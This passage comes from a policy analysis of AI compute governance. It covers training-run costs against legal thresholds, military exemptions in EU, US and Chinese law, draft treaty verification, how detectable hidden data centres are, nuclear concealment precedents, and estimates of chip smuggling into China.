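An AI company's total spending can far exceed the price of a single training run. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts estimates from Epoch AI's data, in which the most expensive single run on record cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Much of the difference pays for serving customers, which a covert group would not do, but some of it pays for experiments. Spending on experiments also comes before the main run. When Epoch AI compares research budgets with final runs at OpenAI and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, it matches each period's spending to the models released a quarter later. A covert group would likewise need chips, and would risk attracting attention, for months before its main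 run began.

Armed and criminal groups would have to meet all of these costs from budgets that mostly serve other purposes.

### The thresholds beside today's largest runs

According to Epoch AI, the largest training run of publicly known size is still xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. By the formula, a run of that size would cost about $950 million at October's rental prices. Epoch's own cost estimates are lower because a company that owns its chips pays only for their wear and electricity during the run, not for a rental company's profit.

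California's threshold of 10^26 is a fifth of that run's compute, the EU's threshold of 10^25 is 2 percent, and the draft treaty's ban at 10^24 is 0.2 percent. A group could therefore exceed the lower thresholds with far fewer resources than a leading company has.

The true frontier in late 2026 is probably higher. Epoch AI finds that the computation used in the largest language-model runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a plausible range of fourfold to sixfold. If that trend has held since Grok 4 came out in July 2025, the largest runs now use around 5 × 10^27 FLOP, and a threshold of 10^26 is only 2 percent of the frontier. Sevilla estimates that a gigawatt site could do about 3 × 10^27 FLOP, so runs of roughly this size are at least physically possible.

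Developers disclose too little for outsiders to be sure how much computation a training run used. When a developer gives no usable details, Epoch AI estimates a language model's training computation from its benchmark scores. This method would tend to underestimate a widely distributed run, because the model would score like one trained with less computation. A regulator that relied on test results to find unreported runs would have the same problem.

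Low thresholds are also difficult to police because so many models exceed them. For thresholds well below the frontier, such as 10^23 FLOP, Epoch AI warns that the number of published models could easily be four times its projections, which count only notable ones. If that many published models can go uncounted, a register of secret ones is unlikely to be complete.

### Why a fixed capability gets cheaper

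A group that wants a model with a particular capability does not need to keep up with the frontier. Its costs depend on how much computation that capability requires and on the price of each operation, both of which fall in the long run.

Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) shows that chip buyers have gotten more performance per dollar over many years, though the chart leaves out electricity, cooling and buildings. Chip rents can still rise for a year or more when demand exceeds supply, as they did in 2026. An actor planning to wait for cheaper hardware might therefore wait longer than it expects.

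Better algorithms have a more dependable effect, because they work on hardware an actor already has. Developers find ways to get the same performance from smaller models, cleaner data or shorter training, as they did with the small models that caught up with GPT-4. Once someone publishes a method, others can use it without paying for the research.

As an illustration, if the computation needed for a fixed capability fell threefold each year and rents stayed the same, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP and $190 million to train today would take about 10^25 FLOP and $21 million in two years, and 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP and a little over $2 million in four. California's law would stop applying to new models of that ability almost at once, and the EU's presumption of systemic risk would stop applying in a little over two years, unless the authorities lowered their thresholds, which they are currently under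 pressure to raise.

The largest companies benefit from the same advances, so a small group may not get any closer to the frontier. But it can still reach a level of ability that was dangerous when only the largest companies had it. How much harm it can do will depend partly on the defences available by then.

The penalty for spreading a run can also be measured as a delay. With the computation needed to train a given model falling threefold a year, a group on a fixed budget that has to use 8 sites gets that model about four months later than a group that can use one. With 10,000 sites and a sixfold penalty, the delay is about 20 months.

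## Which rules reach a state's own training runs

The view that distributed training matters mainly below state level rests partly on the idea that a government training a model for its own army or intelligence services may have no domestic oversight to escape, and so would gain nothing by hiding the run. The laws of the EU, the United States and China mostly support this. Some exempt military and national security work outright, and others apply only to activities, such as selling a model, that a defence ministry with its own model doesn't carry out.

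### Exemptions for defence and national security

The EU AI Act has the most explicit exemption. Under the current Article 2(3), the Act does not apply to AI systems on the market or in use "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", and it leaves member states' powers over national security untouched (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) did not change this. It replaced the paragraphs of Article 2 on product legislation and data protection and added one on overlapping product rules.

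The military exemption, however, refers only to AI systems, while the 10^25 FLOP threshold applies to general-purpose AI models. A model is the trained network, and a system is the product built around it. Two neighbouring exemptions, for scientific research and for development before release, cover "AI systems or AI models". A regulator could therefore argue that the drafters deliberately left models out of the military exemption.

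A ministry would have good answers to that argument. The sentence protecting national security powers applies to the whole Act, including its rules on models. The duties for models also apply only to a provider that places a model on the EU market, which means supplying it "in the course of a commercial activity", for payment or free of charge. A ministry that trains a model and keeps it to itself does not supply it to anyone. Public authorities count as providers under the Act, so a state body that released a model commercially would have the same duties as a company.

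The exemption may be narrower than it looks. *The AI Act National Security Exception*, an analysis on the legal site Verfassungsblog, argues that the exemption contravenes earlier EU case law and that a future ruling could bring the Act into line with it. National security is also hard to separate from public security, which includes ordinary policing. But such a ruling would probably affect surveillance tools more than training runs, because the Act's rules for models would still not cover a model that never reached the market.

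The Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature. The Convention applies first of all to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf, but Article 3 exempts most military and intelligence work. A party "shall not be required to apply this Convention" to activities that protect its national security interests, and national defence is outside the scope. The article also excludes research on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

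Under the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI, national security work must respect international human rights law and democratic institutions, as the European Commission (2025) noted in a proposal for an EU decision on the Convention. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) therefore slightly overstates the national security clause by calling it a blanket exemption. The difference hardly matters for training runs, because the Convention sets no limit on computation, so even a state that applied every article to its army would not need to hide a run.

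### Duties that a ministry never triggers

The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) apply to the use of generative AI to "provide services to the public" in mainland China. They do not cover companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public. They require security assessments for services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people, regardless of how much computation went into the model. An army laboratory could therefore train a very large model for internal use without needing a military exemption from the Measures.

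In the United States, Executive Order 14110 required companies to report large training runs to the federal government. It left military and intelligence uses of AI to a separate presidential memorandum. The reporting requirement therefore did little to restrain the government's own runs, even before the order was repealed.

Its successors are weaker. In October 2025, Data Privacy and Security Insider's *AI at the Frontier* (2025) found no meaningful replacement. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that Executive Order 14409, of June 2026, created a voluntary framework in which frontier developers work with federal agencies on national security assessments. The order explicitly ruled out compulsory licences before a model's release. But that same month, the Commerce Department required Anthropic to obtain export licences for two of its models. The federal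 government can evidently impose binding rules on a developer, but no comparable rule limits what its own agencies may train.

Congress could write a rule that covers the US government's own training runs. Members of the new Congress want stronger AI regulation, but Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, points out that a bill would have to survive a veto from an administration that prefers light regulation.

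California can do even less about federal programmes. Under a long-standing constitutional doctrine, a state cannot directly regulate the federal government's operations. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) excludes "Lawful activity of the federal government" from its definition of catastrophic risk. Legislators added this exemption by amendment, according to a committee analysis from the California State Assembly. The law also counts a developer as large only if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million, a test designed for companies.

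### When a private firm trains the model

Suppose a European firm trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^25 FLOP and sells it to a defence ministry. Read literally, the EU AI Act could require the firm to notify the Commission. The sale looks like commercial supply, so it may count as placing the model on the market, and the Act's military exemption mentions only AI systems, not models.

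The firm would reply that national security remains a matter for member states "regardless of the type of entity" they entrust with the work. *Recital 24*, in the EU AI Act's explanatory preamble, partly supports this argument because it extends the exemption to private as well as public entities, but it too refers to systems. The firm would have a stronger case if it delivered a finished military system, or if its engineers trained the model inside the ministry and never supplied it as a product.

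A firm that also sold the model to banks could not claim the exemption, because the model's purpose would no longer be exclusively military. Modulos' *AI governance for defense across military, dual-use and civilian AI*, a software vendor's guide, likewise concludes that dual-use AI stays within the Act. To keep the exemption, a contractor would have to keep the military model separate from its commercial ones, and so either pay for two training runs or give up the civilian market for that model.

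SB 53 treats contractors differently. If a large Californian company trained a model for the Pentagon that exceeded the law's threshold, delivering it would normally count as deployment because the Pentagon is a third party. The company would then have to publish a transparency report, though it could black out passages to protect national security if it kept the full version for five years. It would also have to report any critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days.

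Depending on how the Pentagon drafts it, the contract could cancel some of these duties. SB 53 does not apply where it "strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract" between a federal body and a frontier developer. A secrecy clause that barred any public mention of the model would probably cancel the duty to publish a transparency report. It might not cancel the duty to file a confidential incident report, unless it also barred disclosure to state officials.

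Federal law can also override SB 53. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft that would set state AI laws aside for three years. Even without a federal override, the public would learn little about a military run from SB 53. The transparency reports it requires must include items such as a model's release date, languages and intended uses, but not the amount of computation or the location of the chips.

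If a ministry is willing to support it, a firm may thus find a defence contract a better way around domestic rules than distributed training, because it can openly use one large site and doesn't waste computation. The exemption could also tempt a government to label a favoured company's commercial project as defence work.

### Checks inside the government

Other parts of government still oversee a ministry that AI law doesn't cover. In the United States, congressional committees on the armed forces and intelligence approve budgets and receive classified briefings. Inspectors general inside federal departments investigate waste and illegality. Agencies also review some programmes internally. Modulos cites the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, which requires senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons and applies to suppliers through their contracts.

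These checks concern money, legality and particular weapons, and none appears to be triggered by a set amount of training computation. A committee might learn of a run through its funding, but a major military power could include the roughly $190 million cost of a 10^26 FLOP run in the budget of a larger classified programme. Countries without an independent legislature may lack even this check.

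Domestic oversight can matter to a state body, since an intelligence agency might want to hide a training run from its own parliament. Distributed training would be a poor way to do this, because more sites add leases and contracts to the budgets that legislators and inspectors examine. The agency would do better to restrict who may know of the programme.

### What a treaty would change

A domestic law depends on the government enforcing it against itself, whereas under a treaty other states can demand evidence of compliance and respond to a breach. They can't do this for military training runs if the treaty leaves out defence, as the Council of Europe's Convention does. A state has something to evade only if the treaty limits training and covers the state's own military runs.

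The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues requires each party "to not conduct training runs above these thresholds" and to stop anyone in its jurisdiction from doing so. The article contains no military exception. For a run large enough to need approval but below the ban, the government must submit the training code, the data and an estimate of the computation. Inspectors from the United States and China must then both approve the run in writing at the site before it begins, so a Chinese army laboratory would need an American inspector's signature. The treaty's technical body could permit larger runs for activities such as medical technology or self-driving vehicles. Defence is not on the list, and either the United States or China could veto an addition.

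Military data centres are inspected less intrusively under the draft, but they still have to be declared if they exceed the size limit. Sensitive facilities may have more automated monitoring and "less extensive physical access for foreign inspectors". If the available methods cannot show that the chips comply with the rules, the operator must switch the chips off. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that armies and intelligence agencies may want no monitoring, and that special treatment for them could make the agreement look unfair.

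The draft's governance may create another weakness. An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, approves challenge inspections, which are visits to suspected sites, and takes proactive decisions by consensus. Read on its own, the consensus article would let either power, unlike smaller parties, block an inspection of its own territory. The other power would then have to rely on its intelligence services.

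Arms control offers some evidence that states will accept oversight of their armed forces. Under the 1991 START treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, the parties carried out hundreds of on-site inspections of nuclear forces in the first few years, and exchanged the locations of strategic arms and nearly all the flight data from missile tests. But the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty left out underground nuclear tests because they were difficult to detect. Military computing is also difficult to monitor. An inspector cannot tell from outside a data centre what the chips are doing, and one who can see their work may also see military secrets. Negotiators might well leave military computing out of an agreement too.

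### What would settle the question

The first half of the sub-state view is largely right under the rules of December 2026. No treaty in force limits training computation, and the main domestic laws do not restrict what a state trains for its own defence. A state may still want to hide a run from rivals who might copy or attack it, but that would be ordinary military secrecy.

A future treaty's clause on military computing would determine whether a state has reason to distribute a prohibited training run. If the treaty exempted military data centres, a government could train a prohibited model in one of them and would have no need to distribute the run. Weak inspections could have nearly the same effect, because the safest place to cheat might be a declared military site whose monitoring the state had learned to defeat. Distributed training becomes attractive to a state when inspections of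 military sites work, because a prohibited run would then have to take place somewhere undeclared.

Before signing a treaty, two governments could let each other's inspectors test the proposed monitoring on a mock military cluster whose operators try to disguise a training run as permitted work. If the inspectors could detect the run without learning what else the cluster was doing, a treaty could cover military computing in practice. If they could not, states would probably insist on an exemption or refuse to sign, and in either case they would have little oversight to evade.

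## Whether states can hide large data centres

A state that trains a prohibited model at an undeclared location can put all its chips in one secret data centre or spread them over several. A single site wastes no computation and needs fewer staff, so the state has reason to spread out only if it cannot hide a large enough site. Public research suggests that satellites can usually find an undisguised data centre above about 10 MW. The size at which they could find a disguised one is much less certain.

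### What satellites can see at each size

Chips turn almost all of their electricity into heat, and cooling equipment is the clearest outside sign of a data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten describe how this sign becomes less visible as sites get smaller. They assume about 1 kW per H100-equivalent, so 10,000 chips need about 10 MW.

A site of that size usually has rows of tall cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. Its computing equipment fits into about 2,000 square metres, and buildings that small rarely have a cooling tower. In the United States, 3 percent of commercial buildings under 18,500 square metres have one, compared with 43 percent of larger ones. A small building with a row of large towers therefore looks unusual from above.

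A 1 MW site with 1,000 chips can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A site with 100 chips fits inside a 12-metre container, and its cooling units look like the ones on 43 percent of US commercial buildings. Satellite images show nothing distinctive at either size. Aircraft can take sharper pictures from more angles, but those pictures also show only the outside.

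The 10 MW line has some experimental support. Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, tested a program that detects whether a satellite image shows a data centre. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the program recognised every data centre above 10 MW and missed all four smaller ones (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW).

Four sites are too few to show that small data centres are invisible. A program that could recognise half of them would still miss all four about one time in sixteen. The sample also contained nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the program might start to fail anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure rests on this one analysis. They say that more effort might reveal smaller sites and that intelligence agencies may have abilities that public research doesn't reflect.

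Recognising a data centre in a satellite image is also easier than finding one in a whole country. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, satellite images are good for following construction but "not well suited" to discovering data centres from scratch. The public can get old images more easily than new ones, and a finished building changes very little. A government with its own satellites can take new images, but it too is most likely to notice a site during construction.

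Even then, the early signs are ambiguous. The Federation followed the construction of a 100 MW data centre in Ajman, United Arab Emirates. In May 2024, five months before the owner announced the project, images showed only two fenced construction yards and some temporary storage units. Most data centres take 18 to 30 months to go from concept to operation, so a verifier would have many chances to look again. A state could avoid much of this exposure by putting its chips in an existing building.

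Researchers miss some data centres even in the United States, where most owners have little reason to hide them. Epoch AI catalogues large data centres using satellite images, permits and company documents. In 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI warns that some are too obscure to appear in news reports or databases, and that the many sites below 100 MW could together provide significant AI computing power.

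A verifier who used electricity records to find every steady 10 MW load in a country would still have to find out which of them were running AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 MW, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. Smelters, paper mills, large hospitals and cryptocurrency mines also use a lot of power around the clock, and US officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States.

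### Sites that a state deliberately hides

These estimates assume that nobody has disguised the site. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if a state is trying to hide sites, verifiers cannot rule out undeclared ones of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, but they also say that active concealment needs much more research. Their range is not evidence that any state could hide 100,000 chips.

A state could hide computing hardware underground, inside a factory or in an unlisted room of a declared data centre. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) judge that states are unlikely to choose underwater sites over underground or disguised ones on land. Baker and colleagues expect inspectors to struggle to find any well-hidden site with strong operational security.

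Hiding one sign of a data centre often creates another. A state can keep a site out of the utility's records by generating its own power, which Koopmanschap and Barten consider relatively straightforward at any size. But generators can be seen from the air. According to the Federation of American Scientists, photographs taken from a chartered aircraft in April 2025 showed 35 gas turbines at xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis, which had permission for 15.

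An underground site has no visible main building, but it still has to release its heat. Its fans and compressors also cause vibrations that seismic sensors may pick up. The sensors have to be nearby, so they can help confirm a suspected site but cannot be used to search a whole country. Vibration dampening could also prevent them from detecting the site.

A state could also hide a data centre beside a large factory, such as a steel mill, where its electricity use would be less noticeable. Parshall considers a site of 20,000 H100s, which would draw about 32 MW, and assumes that its host would need to use at least five times as much power to mask it. Around fifty refineries, chemical complexes, steel mills, smelters and similar plants in the United States are big enough, and inspectors could feasibly visit them all. For a site of 2,048 chips, which would draw 3.3 MW, the number of possible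 hosts rises to just under a thousand.

A country with more heavy industry would have more places to hide a data centre, and a foreign verifier might not get an accurate list of those places.

### What chip records can rule out

Because buildings are hard to search, much of the case against a large secret site depends on counting chips. Epoch AI could not match 4.5 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of these, since smaller known companies own some. That would leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for. They treat this number as an approximate upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

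This limit is too loose to be very reassuring. If every missing chip were as fast as an H100, a million of them could perform about 3 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days, six times the computation used to train Grok 4. The chips probably have many owners in many countries, so no single state is likely to have them all. But a state would need only 3,200 of them, or about one in 300, for a 90-day run of 10^25 FLOP.

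Ownership figures do not show where chips are. Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres covers only 15 percent of the 20.2 million chips, though it is not meant to include small sites. A government with enough power over a domestic company could divert some of the company's chips to a secret project without changing the ownership figures.

A treaty could reveal more than public records do, because inspectors could ask known owners to present their chips. If inspectors also tracked every new chip from the factory, a secret site could use only chips that the state had diverted earlier. Koopmanschap and Barten think frontier chips cannot be made covertly today, because the factories are too large and complex. The hidden stock would therefore age while declared data centres received newer hardware.

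The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a plan for a US-Chinese agreement in July 2026. The group estimates that if China began a year before such a deal, it could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. A reader quotes this estimate in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*. It is an 80 percent range and assumes that the United States carries out the plan competently. The group says that its members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an Astral Codex Ten blog post by a contributor to the plan, gives the corresponding estimate that the two countries could track down 98.5 percent of existing chips.

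The same percentages of today's 20.2 million chips would be roughly 20,000 to 280,000 chips. Even 20,000 H100s is about six times the number needed for a 90-day training run of 10^25 FLOP. Chip accounting can therefore make an enormous secret project unlikely, but it cannot rule out one that exceeds the lower thresholds.

### At which thresholds spreading out would help

How much a state gains from distributing its training depends on the size of run a treaty forbids. The table shows how large a single site a state would need for four sizes of run, assuming 16-bit arithmetic and 40 percent utilisation, as in the earlier cost estimates. The lower power figures assume Koopmanschap and Barten's 1 kW per chip, and the higher ones assume Parshall's 1.6 kW, which allows more for cooling.

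| Training run | H100s to finish in 90 days | Power | H100s to finish in two years | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 320 | 0.3–0.5 MW | 40 | 0.04–0.06 MW |
| 10^25 FLOP | 3,200 | 3–5 MW | 400 | 0.4–0.6 MW |
| 10^26 FLOP | 32,000 | 32–51 MW | 4,000 | 4–6 MW |
| 10^27 FLOP | 320,000 | 320–510 MW | 40,000 | 40–64 MW |

A state could break the treaty draft's 10^24 FLOP ban in three months using one site of about half a megawatt, which satellites would have little chance of recognising. Another proposal in Koopmanschap and Barten's survey sets its ban at 10^25 FLOP. A 90-day run of that size needs 3 to 5 MW, a range in which Clymer's program either failed or had nothing to find. In both cases, a state could probably hide the whole run at one site and would gain very little from splitting it between several.

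A run of 10^26 FLOP is harder to hide if the state wants to finish it quickly. Finishing in 90 days at one site would require at least 32 MW, well above the 10 MW line. The state could instead divide the run among about ten sites of 3 to 5 MW, which would require some extra computation, or use one site of 4 to 6 MW for two years. Parshall calculates that 2,048 chips at a single site would be enough over two years, assuming 8-bit arithmetic, which halves the number of chips needed.

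Two years may be too long to wait for a model, however. Using Rahman's assumptions about how far a treaty would slow progress, Parshall estimates that the longest run worth starting is about two years. At today's pace of progress, the limit is about four and a half months, and finishing a run of 10^26 FLOP in that time would take about 21,000 chips and at least 21 MW. A treaty that slowed AI development would therefore make it more attractive to cheat by training slowly at one small site.

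Two other proposals in the survey would ban training above 10^27 FLOP. Slowing down a run of that size would not be enough to hide it at a single site, which would draw 40 to 64 MW even over two years, or about 32 MW with Parshall's 8-bit arithmetic. Ten to twelve sites of 2,048 chips could do the same work at 3.3 MW each. A state would gain most from distributed training in this case, and it would want about a dozen medium-sized sites rather than thousands of tiny ones.

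A stricter treaty therefore gives a state less reason to distribute a run, because the runs it forbids are small enough for one modest building. If states can reliably disguise much larger sites, they would have little need for distribution at any of the thresholds in these proposals. With 100,000 H100s in one place, a state could finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in about a month and one of 10^27 in under ten months.

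More efficient chips will also let a state fit more computing power into a site of a given size. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that one American data centre runs 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 MW of computing equipment, and projects 904,000 on 395 MW by the third quarter of 2028. At those ratios, 10 MW of equipment supports about 8,400 H100-equivalents today and would support about 23,000 in 2028. A state that could not get new chips would miss most of this gain.

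### Four secret nuclear programmes and sites

States have hidden large prohibited facilities before, and secret nuclear sites are the closest precedent. The dates below are approximate, and foreign intelligence services knew about some of the sites before the public did.

| Site or programme | Work began | Exposed | Time hidden | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq's uranium enrichment programme | Early 1980s | 1991 | About nine years | Inspections after the Gulf War, with help from a defector |
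| Natanz enrichment plant, Iran | About 2000 | 2002 | About two years | An exiled Iranian opposition group |
| Fordow enrichment plant, Iran | About 2006 | 2009 | About three years | Western intelligence services |
| al-Kibar reactor, Syria | About 2001 | 2007 | About six years | Photographs from inside the building, which Israel obtained |

Iraq is the most troubling case for a verifier because it pursued enrichment in secret during the 1980s while international inspectors regularly visited its declared nuclear facilities. It concealed the heavy power supply to its main enrichment plant at Tarmiya by burying the cables from a distant substation. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, writes that inspections at the time focused on declared facilities and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones, and that Iraq nearly developed a nuclear weapon.

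Governments responded with newer agreements, called Additional Protocols, that make it much easier for inspectors to investigate suspect sites, often after a tip from a national intelligence agency. Baker found no known major failures under these agreements, though a secret programme that had escaped detection completely would not appear in the record.

Iran had not enriched any uranium at Natanz or Fordow when those sites came to light, and Israel bombed al-Kibar before the reactor had operated. A state might complete a training run at a secret data centre sooner. At the usual pace, planning and construction would take 18 to 30 months, and a 90-day training run would bring the total to between 21 and 33 months. A state that kept the site secret for as long as Iran hid Fordow could complete the run, and one that used an existing building might need much less time.

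Late discovery would also be less useful. Bombing an enrichment plant stops it from producing more material, but bombing a data centre would not destroy a finished model that the state had already copied to other computers. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) argues that a verification system that detects a prohibited run only after the model has been copied provides information but no warning.

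AI chips may be harder to trace than nuclear material. Uranium and plutonium are fairly rare and give off radiation, which Baker says makes them unusually easy to track. Inspectors can sometimes find particles of enriched uranium years after the work that produced them. AI chips leave no radioactive trace, so inspectors might find only an empty hall with an unusually large power supply if a state had removed its chips before they arrived.

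A modern centrifuge plant needs relatively little electricity, so a state can put one inside a mountain without an obvious power or cooling system. A data centre with 30,000 chips needs tens of megawatts and has to get rid of the same amount of heat, so its operators can move or disguise the power and cooling equipment but cannot do without it.

Chips also come from far fewer places. Iran could build its own centrifuges, whereas a state that wants advanced chips usually depends on a handful of foreign factories. According to Baker, obtaining weapon-usable material is the hardest step in making a nuclear bomb, so nuclear inspectors concentrate on that material. A treaty body could concentrate on chips in the same way, but it would start with a much larger untracked stock than nuclear inspectors ever faced, because companies have already bought millions of AI chips with no such treaty in place.

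### Insiders and intercepted messages

Evidence other than satellite images could also expose a large secret data centre. In at least three of the four nuclear cases, the decisive evidence came from defectors, dissidents or material from inside the site. Any of the builders, electricians, technicians and engineers who worked on a secret data centre might talk. Baker and colleagues add that data centres contain many specialised components besides AI chips, so suppliers' documents could also reveal a hidden site.

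Larger sites employ more people and leave more records, so small sites seem easier to hide. But a distributed run needs trusted staff at every site, whereas a state can put one large site behind a single fence and limit who enters. A state therefore has reason to spread its chips out if it mainly fears satellites, but may do better to keep them together if it mainly fears informers.

Interception is also a greater danger to a distributed run than to a single site. Koopmanschap and Barten explain that the heavy traffic between chips in a training cluster stays on the site's internal network, which a state can disconnect from the outside world. Distributed sites have to keep exchanging updates, if only occasionally. Encryption hides the content, but an intelligence service that found one site could try to trace its connections to the others.

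It is unclear how well these detection methods would work, because governments keep their best ones secret. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, recommends that intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor AI computing power without another country's cooperation. The Iraqi programme is also a reason for caution, since it involved thousands of people and still stayed hidden until after a war. Insiders could expose a large secret site, but a government that can punish them and their families may keep them quiet long enough to finish a training run.

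### What a blind trial could settle

Governments could replace some of this guesswork with blind detection trials. The organisers would choose a region containing data centres of, say, 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100 MW among ordinary factories and warehouses. Analysts would receive the images and records that a treaty would provide, but not the number of data centres. The organisers would then record how many sites the analysts found and missed, how many false alarms they raised and how long they took.

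Another team, with a budget a state might have, would have to disguise some of the sites. Otherwise the trial would measure only how well analysts find buildings that nobody is hiding. The disguised sites could use electric heaters instead of real AI chips, since heaters could draw the same power and produce the same heat.

The trial would also have to be much larger than Clymer's. Analysts would have to find every one of about 30 sites of each size to show with 95 percent confidence that they miss no more than one in ten. Informers would be harder to test, because participants in an exercise do not face the same dangers and temptations as people in a secret programme.

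If analysts usually found disguised 30 MW sites but missed 5 MW ones, distributed training would give a state a real way around a ban at 10^26 or 10^27 FLOP. If they also missed the 30 MW sites, a state could often train at a single site instead. If they reliably found even the 5 MW sites, a state would have to spread a large run across many more, smaller sites, which would waste more computation and involve more people who might reveal it.

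Daley recommends joint tests in which the parties agree beforehand what kind of cheating to test for, disclose the funding and let independent teams repeat the work. A panel that both sides trust could examine the sensitive results and publish its conclusions without explaining how to evade detection. Scientists spent two decades developing and testing methods for verifying the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, and Daley argues that AI governance needs much faster cycles of development and testing.

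Governments would have to decide how much risk to accept, because test results could not settle that question. During talks on a nuclear test ban in early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Daley writes that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty was tolerable, not seismological findings. The parties to an AI treaty would likewise have to decide how large an undeclared training run verifiers must be able to find, how often and how quickly.

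## States short of chips: smuggled hardware and rented cloud

A state that can guard a secret site still needs chips to put in it, and US export controls prevent China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from freely buying the best AI chips. A state short of chips may need to train across chips that it cannot gather in one place. Such states are the main exception to the view that distributed training matters mostly to non-state actors.

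A RAND report on Europe, quoted in Chip Briefing's *Weekly* (2026), found that distributed training adds no chips but could let Europe pool clusters that are each too small for frontier work. A sanctioned state's gain from pooling its chips would depend on how scattered they are and what stops it from moving them to one place.

### China's four sources of computing power

China has far more AI chips than the other three states. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese organisations can use about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, more than an eighth of the world total.

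| Source | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Domestic chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |

A colleague separately estimated what China's models would need and reached nearly the same total. This agreement supports the total more than it supports the split between sources.

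China can pass the 10^26 FLOP threshold using domestic chips, without smuggled chips or distributed training. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates from satellite images and chip sales that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia runs 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 36,000 to 141,000. If those chips worked as efficiently as the H100s in the earlier cost estimates, they could finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in about five weeks.

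China is short of the chips it would need to match the largest American training runs. The world's largest AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times Horinger's capacity. A training run of 5 × 10^27 FLOP, which may be roughly the current frontier, would take nearly five years at Horinger. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that China's total number of chips matters less than whether it can centralise enough of them.

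Huawei is unlikely to fill the gap soon. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) projects that Huawei will produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. An Institute for Progress estimate, which Feith cited in congressional testimony, is lower, at 1 to 2 percent of US production in 2026. The United States loosened its controls slightly in January 2026, when it began reviewing exports of Nvidia's H200 to Chinese commercial buyers case by case instead of presuming refusal.

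### How researchers estimate smuggling

The most detailed public estimate is in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which calculates the number of smuggled chips in two ways.

Epoch AI produced one estimate of how many chips were smuggled into China. It started with the cases alleged in indictments and news investigations from 2024 and 2025, which add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It lowered this figure to account for false or exaggerated allegations and for chips that never reached China, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling. Its median estimate was 530,000 H100-equivalents.

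The other calculation starts with the Chinese grey market. Epoch AI multiplied the probable number of sellers in 2024, between 38 and 150, by the number of chips each might sell in a year, between about 200 and 12,000. It then added an allowance for buyers who bypassed these sellers, which raised the median estimate to 700,000 chips.

Epoch AI estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the computing power inside the country. The 90 percent range is 290,000 to 1.6 million, mainly because the rate at which smuggling is detected is a guess. Epoch AI's median for that rate is 25 percent, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, but it considers anything from 10 to 80 percent plausible.

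ChinaTalk's estimate of 452,000 is fairly close, but the two estimates are not independent, because both build on an earlier study by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), which estimated that smugglers moved 140,000 chips in 2024. A single case can also change the estimates a lot. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 when one large prosecution became public.

US prosecutors charged several employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, with diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware through a front company. The indictment explicitly traces $510 million of it to China. Another large case involves Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, although Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. These two cases make up nearly 90 percent of Epoch AI's list, and courts have not yet tested most of the allegations.

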